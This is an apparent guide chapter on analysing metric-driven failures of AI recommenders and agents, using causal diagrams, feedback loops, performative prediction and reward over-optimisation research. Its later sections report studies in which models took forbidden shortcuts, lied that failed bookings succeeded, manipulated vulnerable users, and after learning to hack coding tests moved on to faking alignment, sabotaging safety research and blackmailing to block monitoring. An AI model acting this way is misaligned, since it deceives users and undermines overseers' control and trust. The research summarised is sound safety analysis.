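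Armstrong and Gorman illustrate a harder problem with a mobile game that profits by selling weapons. The game can match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player then overrates the mace, but also learns how to use one. Designers might try the same repair and predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. But the data contain no players who learned about maces without also coming to overrate them, so a predictor could attribute the purchases to either change and fit the data equally well. If it attributes them to the knowledge, the game will keep promoting the mace despite the new objective.

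The news site has the same problem in the last row of the table. If inflammatory stories always harden opinions before the reader clicks, the site never observes how moderate readers respond to them, so it can't use its data to distinguish case A from case B. A person's click on the first story they see comes closest to the missing evidence, which is a reason to accept the loss of data. If the direct arrow from stories to predicted clicks includes reading habits that change along with opinions, those habits also need their own node.

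Retraining the predictor can also bring the incentive back. In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) learns to predict the reward, and another (the actor) chooses actions. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and no path runs to it through the state of the world, but the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control that state. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by showing that the two components together can be modelled as one agent that maximises the actual reward. A news site could create the same kind of pair by retraining its click predictor every night on clicks from readers whose opinions it has already influenced. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues observed something similar when they let the overseer's approval depend on outcomes, which made reward hacking over several steps possible again.

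In all these cases, the diagram is missing a node or arrow, or its decision node covers too little of the system. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know which arrows to draw because they built the system and its objective. Designers know much less about how stories affect readers. A diagram also can't easily show relationships that change over time. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a diagram of its own task and revise it as it works. The agent's draft could save an analyst time, but somebody would still have to justify each missing arrow.

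### From an incentive to a behaviour

A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best estimate of each. But predicting above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict.

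Models did not learn this trick in ordinary training. That often changed when Krueger and colleagues trained several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The performance measure was the same, but selection between copies could respond to effects that reached beyond a single round.

For the news site, nightly training on immediate clicks might hide the incentive to change opinions, but a two-week product experiment reveals it by favouring the version whose readers have already changed their opinions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that training for long-term results gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift preferences. The analyst should therefore draw one diagram for each optimiser on the metric form. In the product team's diagram, the decision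 node is "version to launch".

An incentive also has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proves that if an agent has the same available actions and payoffs under two incentive schemes, its optimal action is the same under both. Su calls the result trivial but useful as a test. If the news site's executives adopt a target for reader trust but the training reward still counts only clicks, the recommender's best policy doesn't change. The target may change what managers launch, but that effect belongs in the diagram of the managers' decisions.

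Su also ran 240 trials with two language models and 60 tasks. Prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), although an experiment of this size could miss a small one. A policy that allocated computing resources by task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that extra resources help, but not that an agent was responding to a reward.

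Agents often ignore a useful shortcut even when it is available. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually useful and usually forbidden. In one task, the agent could fix a budget shortfall by taking another team's cloud credits without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The researchers didn't train the models on these tasks, so the rate could be much higher in a system whose training rewards the shortcut directly.

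### Filling in the cause column

The path can now go into the worksheet as a cause. This step isn't part of Everitt and colleagues' method, and the entries below are illustrative. The side effect has its own row because the redesign removes only the incentive.

| Column | Opinions as a means to clicks | Opinions changed as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The recommender picks stories that shift opinions in ways that bring more clicks | The recommender picks stories for their immediate appeal, and these also harden opinions |
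| Cause | The reward counts actual clicks, which creates the path stories shown → influenced opinions → clicks | The stories with the most immediate appeal are also the ones that harden opinions |
| Condition to check | Training or product experiments count clicks made after opinions have shifted | Readers click on these stories even before their opinions change |
| Effect | Readers hold more extreme views than they otherwise would | The same |
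| After the redesign | No path, provided the predictor doesn't learn from influenced clicks | Cause still present |

The diagram shows only that the incentive is possible, so "The reward causes manipulation" would be too strong an entry for the first cause. The path doesn't justify an occurrence rating either.

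## Following the effects over time

The effect column for Ford's steering system could stop at "no directional control", because any crash would follow within seconds. A metric-driven failure usually lasts much longer. Nobody intervenes while the metric is rising, and the system keeps retraining on the results of its own behaviour. The immediate effect of a regretted video is a few wasted minutes. After a year of success on the same metric, the service may have different users, and people may be making different videos for it.

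The classical FMEA worksheet has no column for time. Causal loop diagrams, a short calculation and the theory of performative prediction can all help an analyst trace effects over time, though none of them comes from an FMEA standard.

### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram shows how quantities affect one another, including how an effect can strengthen or weaken its own cause. It belongs to system dynamics, a field the engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s. Analysts draw causal loop diagrams to find feedback loops, which the causal influence diagrams used to test for incentives can't contain.

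Each arrow has a sign. A plus means that when the first quantity rises, the second ends up higher than it otherwise would have been. A minus means that it ends up lower. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, which means it amplifies any change. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts the change. Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay. Delays matter because a reinforcing loop that repeats every night can run hundreds of times before a balancing loop that takes a year has any effect.

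To draw the diagram from a worksheet row, such as the one on regretted videos, the analyst can work as follows:

1. Rewrite the entries as quantities that can rise or fall. "Shows content users later regret" becomes "share of regretted videos".
2. Connect causes to effects with signed arrows.
3. For each effect, ask whether it changes anything that an optimiser on the metric form responds to. The answers close the loops.
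4. Mark the delays.

The recommender's diagram might contain these four loops, all of them invented:

| Loop | Path | Type | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Share of regretted videos → (+) clicks on them → (+) share | Reinforcing | One night |
| Boredom | Share → (+) boredom with them → (−) clicks on them → (+) share | Balancing | Weeks |
| Departure | Share → (+) departures of users who dislike them → (+) click rate among those who stay → (+) share | Reinforcing | Months |
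| Supply | Share → (+) earnings of the people who make them → (+) number made → (+) share | Reinforcing | Months or years |

The departure loop is easy to get wrong. When users who dislike the videos leave, the click rate would go up because they no longer bring down the average. Losing them may still lead to a correction if managers also watch the number of users.

The diagram doesn't show which loop is strongest, and each arrow is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. The evidence for a loop can be uneven, as with the one proposed for the social network X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's account, users reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm treats the replies as interest, and it then shows them more such posts.

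Epstein and colleagues compared the values expressed in posts with the stated values of 715 American users. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, while posts that the algorithm favoured tended to conflict with them (−0.15). In code that the company published in 2023, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. There is much less evidence about replies. Among Democrats, replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values (−0.07), but among Republicans they didn't (0.06). Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, and the study had only 961 usable engagement events, from 149 people over 24 hours. The researchers didn't observe the feedback loop over time, and they say that it still needs a causal test.

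### A small recursion

A few lines of arithmetic can show how fast a loop might work. Every number in this example is illustrative. Suppose users click on 12 per cent of the regretted videos they see and 10 per cent of the others. In each round, the recommender reallocates exposure in proportion to clicks. If s is the regretted videos' share of exposure, then

next s = 0.12s / (0.12s + 0.10(1 − s)).

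The ratio of regretted videos to others, s/(1 − s), therefore grows by a factor of 0.12/0.10 = 1.2 in every round. If the share starts at 10 per cent, the ratio starts at 1/9. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰/9, or about 0.69, which makes the share 41 per cent. Suppose also that average satisfaction is 1 − 0.8s.

| Rounds | Share of regretted videos | Clicks per 100 videos | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
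| 0 | 10% | 10.2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 41% | 10.8 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 81% | 11.6 | 0.35 |

Clicks rise by about 14 per cent while satisfaction falls by more than 60 per cent. A team that checked only the first round would see satisfaction fall from 0.92 to 0.91 and might reasonably ignore the change.

The model has only the training loop, so the share of regretted videos keeps growing until they fill almost the whole feed. We can add the boredom loop by changing one assumption, so that the click rate on regretted videos is 0.12 − 0.04s, which falls as their share s grows.

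| Rounds | Share of regretted videos | Clicks per 100 videos | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.16 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 27% | 10.25 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 41% | 10.15 | 0.67 |
| Eventually | 50% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

The share now stops rising at half, where both kinds of video get 10 clicks per 100. Boredom limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The recommender also ends up with fewer clicks than it started with. Clicks peak when the share is 25 per cent, but the recommender goes past that point. It compares the two kinds at their current click rates and doesn't account for how its choices will change those rates.

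### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this problem in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. In the boredom example, if we count each missed click as a loss, the stable share is 50 per cent and the optimal share is 25 per cent.

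"Optimal" here refers only to the loss, as Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example shows. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model estimates the probability of heads as ½ + θX, and this prediction shifts the true probability to ½ + μX + εθX. The table gives the results for X = +1, with illustrative values of 0.2 for both μ and ε.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
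|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

Without the model's influence, the coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time. The stable model's predictions are accurate, but the optimal model has a smaller error because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an optimal model needn't have the lowest loss on its own data. On a news site, a click predictor that is optimal in this sense might make the site's readers more predictable.

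#### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining on the latest batch. With the coin, this gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and each change is a fifth of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

In the general theorem, ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. A shift in the data can move the best model further when β is large or γ is small. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. The condition keeps this factor below 1, so the distance keeps shrinking.

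If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. They also simulated a lender, using credit records for 18,357 people. Applicants could alter details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed these details slightly, but failed to settle when they changed them a lot.

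An analyst can rarely check the condition directly. Companies seldom know ε, and a neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures how the data change with the network's predictions. As a rough check, an analyst can compare successive retrained models; if they differ less and less, the system is probably approaching a stable point.

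Stability is weak reassurance, though. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model has only a weak effect on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs one case where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and another where retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. Even a model that is both stable and optimal has only been shown to do well on its metric. A company also has to find out whether its model is causing the change, since tastes shift for other reasons too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with detecting changes caused by predictions in a stream of data.

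### Changing the audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts. But a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away users whose behavior it predicts poorly.

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service to study this. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic always grows a little, and the user becomes more or less likely to return depending on how much they like that article. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with competing copies, as in their number-prediction test.

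Competition made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also shifted the user base and users' interests faster, and shifted the interests further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Competition increased these shifts among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate but reduced them among less accurate ones. A team that tested an early, weak version could therefore conclude that there was no problem.

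The simulation can't show how common this is, because the researchers built the shifts into it. Their results also depended on a mixed starting audience and on users leaving faster than their interests changed. They tried rotating the recommenders between separate audiences, so that none would benefit from its own influence. This had worked in their simpler tests but didn't work well here.

### Evidence from real feeds

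Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited the feed of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them, plus the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each one came from.

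The differences below are in standard deviations, relative to the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement-based feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

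Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. The metric therefore rose even though users said they wanted fewer of the political tweets that the feed favoured. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

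This is good evidence for the first arrow, from ranking by engagement to angrier content. We can learn little from it about later effects, because the audit covered a single moment. Milli and colleagues point out that over time an algorithm also influences which accounts people follow and what they write, so the chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence.

Longer experiments have had mixed results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They saw less uncivil language, but the cut had no measurable effect on eight measures of their attitudes, including hostility between parties and belief in false claims.

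In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Switching it off for existing users of the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect, so an experiment that only switched it off could miss the effect of switching it on. Neither change significantly affected hostility between parties.

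Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Some of the asymmetry may come from differences between the two groups, because users had chosen their original feeds themselves. Still, an analyst shouldn't assume that removing a cause reverses its effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, adds that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

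In the longest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They assigned 9,386 users to one of five new rankings or to the ordinary feed. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale; it had grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change.

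These experiments detected little harm to attitudes, much less than many critics of social media would expect. But none of them changed the feeds of more than about 23,000 people, so writers had no reason to write differently and the supply loop hardly came into play. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, which is plausible but untested.

An analyst could enter these findings in an extended effect column for a news feed that ranks posts by engagement:

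| When | Effect | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Readers see angrier political posts than they say they want | Good, from the Twitter audit |
| Weeks | Readers follow accounts that the feed promoted and keep following them | One experiment on X |
| Months | Readers grow more hostile to the other party | Mixed, and the effects are small |
| Years | Writers produce more of what the feed rewards | Plausible, but outside the scope of these experiments |

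### A trace over decades

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) follows the same process through a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves their vote. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects society to get much better at reaching measurable goals and to rely increasingly on systems that pursue them.

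At first people notice when a proxy goes wrong, and they improve it. Then the systems become too complex for people to repair by reasoning, and the repairs themselves come to depend on trial and error towards some measurable goal. In one example, a police force reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Nobody can point to the moment when things went wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while. In a loop diagram, the balancing loop in which people notice and repair failures weakens as the reinforcing loop of success and reliance strengthens.

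Commenters complained that the essay lacked concrete detail. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, objects that it doesn't explain why society couldn't reverse course, or how bad the result would be. Clarke suggests five reasons why a reversal might fail:

- An organisation that gives up a profitable system falls behind its competitors.
- People who benefit from the systems lobby against regulation.
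- Most indicators look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
- Society loses the skills it would need to manage without the systems.
- The systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores.

The first four have clear historical precedents. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers, as a case where a metric may have done more harm than good. Cities became much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crimes. In New York, reported crime fell by 80 per cent in one year's figures, while officers put the real fall at about 40 per cent. Clarke's source for this is a podcast, so the numbers are weak evidence. Clarke also notes that the pressure on academics to publish does some harm but may do more good, so a flawed metric needn't lead to disaster.

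In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agrees with much of this but questions how hard the failures would be to detect. Shah argues that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human minds, so replacing people with them needn't make failures harder to detect. Another commenter replies that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why an algorithm showed someone a post. Much depends on whether AI replaces individual workers within institutions that still check their work, or replaces whole institutions. Shah thinks AI is more likely to replace individual workers while there is still time to prevent the failure.

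### Compounding errors and where to stop

A trace becomes less reliable with every link. If each of five links has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole trace has a 33 per cent chance. If the analyst can only estimate each link's chance as somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent, the trace's chance could be anywhere from 17 to 59 per cent.

Christiano's later and more detailed version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, assumes that, compared with what Christiano expects, AI is harder to align, society copes more competently and the outcome is worse. Christiano places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If these three were independent, the chance of a story at least that extreme on all of them would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 125. They aren't independent, because harder alignment makes a worse outcome more likely. This range also isn't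 the chance of a catastrophe, which could happen in many other ways.

Reinforcing loops also make errors grow. In the first recursion, suppose the true click rate on regretted videos could be anywhere from 11.5 to 12.5 per cent. After one round, their share would be between 11.3 and 12.2 per cent, so the uncertainty would hardly matter. After 20 rounds, it would be between 65 and 91 per cent. A balancing loop can instead shrink an error in the starting figure. With boredom in the model, the share ends at 50 per cent whether it starts at 10 or 30.

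There is no published rule for when an analyst should stop tracing effects, but there are some practical limits. Once the path returns to a quantity already on the diagram, drawing a loop back to it is more useful than adding another row of effects. The analyst can also stop when further effects wouldn't change the severity rating or the choice of control. For example, if regret and lost trust already justify replacing the click metric, the analyst doesn't need to work out how it would affect the next election.

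If a link has no evidence behind it and nobody knows how to test it, the team should record it on the worksheet as an open question and leave the links beyond it out of the ratings. However, the team shouldn't stop just because an effect falls outside the metric's counting period or in another department's area, since the metric is most likely to miss those effects. Christiano's scenario goes well past the last link a product team could test. For such a team, it is mainly useful for suggesting what to monitor now, such as whether the company still has enough staff who could choose and check content without the model.

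## Checking by experiment whether the behaviour appears

Even if a causal diagram shows that a behaviour might raise the metric, the team needs an experiment to find out whether a system learns it. The team optimises the metric harder than it plans to in practice, measures the intended outcome separately, and looks for the point where the two stop improving together. This design comes from research on reward models, not from an FMEA standard.

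One of the coding agent's rows reads "The code recognises test inputs and returns stored answers". To test it, the team needs five things:

1. A prediction. With enough training, the agent will pass more of the tests it can see and fewer of the tests it can't.
2. A separate measure of the intended outcome, such as hidden tests. The team mustn't train on these or use them to decide when to stop, because they would then become another metric under pressure.
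3. Extra pressure. The team trains for four times as long as planned and saves copies of the agent along the way.
4. A comparison. A second agent trains for just as long on tests whose inputs change every time, so stored answers are useless. If its hidden score falls too, the trick isn't the explanation.
5. Repeats. Chance affects training, so one run of each kind isn't enough.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

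| Training, compared with the plan | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 38% |
| Half | 62% | 57% |
| As planned | 74% | 63% |
| Double | 88% | 61% |
| Four times | 97% | 44% |

A widening gap between the columns means the metric increasingly overstates the agent's progress. This alone needn't be harmful, since the hidden score can still be rising. Here the hidden score rises until somewhere around the planned amount of training, so a team that stopped as planned would have seen only improvement, but further training makes the software worse.

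### Over-optimisation curves

For a chat assistant, the separate measure would be people's considered judgement, which is expensive to collect thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score the answers.

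The researchers optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, the gold score R follows

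best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

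For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to calculate. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000. The prediction held, so the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it.

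Larger proxies and more preference data both made over-optimisation milder. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising that distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

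The biggest weakness is that the gold model is itself only a proxy for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected the curves to stop fitting for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that training methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

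### How much pressure is enough

A test should apply more pressure than the product will face before anyone next reviews the metric. The metric form gives a starting point for estimating that pressure. If a product team tries twenty page layouts a month and reviews its metric once a year, it will choose among 240 layouts between reviews. Picking the best of 240 random layouts in a test would still apply too little pressure, because each month's designs build on the last winner. Picking the best of 1,000 would be safer, although no published rule gives the margin.

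The preference data also limit how far a team can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks over-optimising. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful K but raises the best possible gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but the theory behind it treats the quality of answers as independent and normally distributed, and the judge was again a model.

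KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A team therefore can't use a best-of-n test, which takes less compute, to determine what KL distance is safe for reinforcement learning. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, so the team should also record the proxy score.

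If the intended outcome falls, the size of the drop matters more than the fact that it fell. Karwowski and colleagues measure the drop from the highest true reward reached during optimisation to the true reward at the end, on a scale where the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the invented coding example, the equivalent is a drop of 19 percentage points. If the outcome never falls, the result should be recorded as "no drop up to four times the planned training", since the peak may come with more training.

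### Training on users' approval

The average outcome can also look fine while a few people are badly harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They set up four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

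Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.

In these first experiments, every user would reward such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

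A random sample could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A sample needs about 150 users for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. It makes more sense to recruit or simulate vulnerable users on purpose and report their results separately.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were little better at detecting the harm. Scores often barely changed after the harmful training, and didn't change at all when 2 per cent of users were gameable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but hardly reduced the harm. When the researchers used another model to filter out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them.

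The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in real products. Language models played all the users, partly for ethical reasons. The users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed the explicit hint. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### Competing for an audience

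A company can also reward harmful messages without asking anyone for feedback, by keeping whichever message wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this for product pitches, election statements and social-media posts. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of messages based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people voted on each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the voters' comments.

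Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
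| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Most of the rates rose, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The headline figures make the increases look larger than they are. The abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell.

The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation. Qwen's gain in votes in that version of the training was 2.4 points. A gain of 4.9 means that simulated voters preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's in 54.9 per cent of direct comparisons. The gains do not measure changes in sales or turnout.

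El and Zou checked one part of the simulation on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). That is close to the simulated result and is good evidence that the sales gain was real, but it doesn't show that people would keep buying after learning that a description was false. When the researchers described the simulated audience by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

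Two additions would make this a better test of a worksheet row. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so they can't separate the effect of competition from that of further training in general. A third model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate these. They also measured harm only before and after a fixed amount of training, and measuring it at several points in between would show how it changes as training continues.

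### When reward hacking spreads

A behaviour may spread beyond the tasks where training rewarded it, although a worksheet row usually assumes that it doesn't. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid reported such a case. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable flaws, including tasks from the company's production training. Some of the models that learned to cheat on the code also began to behave badly in unrelated ways. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these included pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

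Jose and Stastny then tested the claim on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct code would fail. The model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. Its instructions hinted at how to cheat. A comparison group trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

The researchers then looked for misbehaviour that had nothing to do with code. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. This suggests that cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase.

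When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking favourably. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A team therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to predict what later training will do to it.

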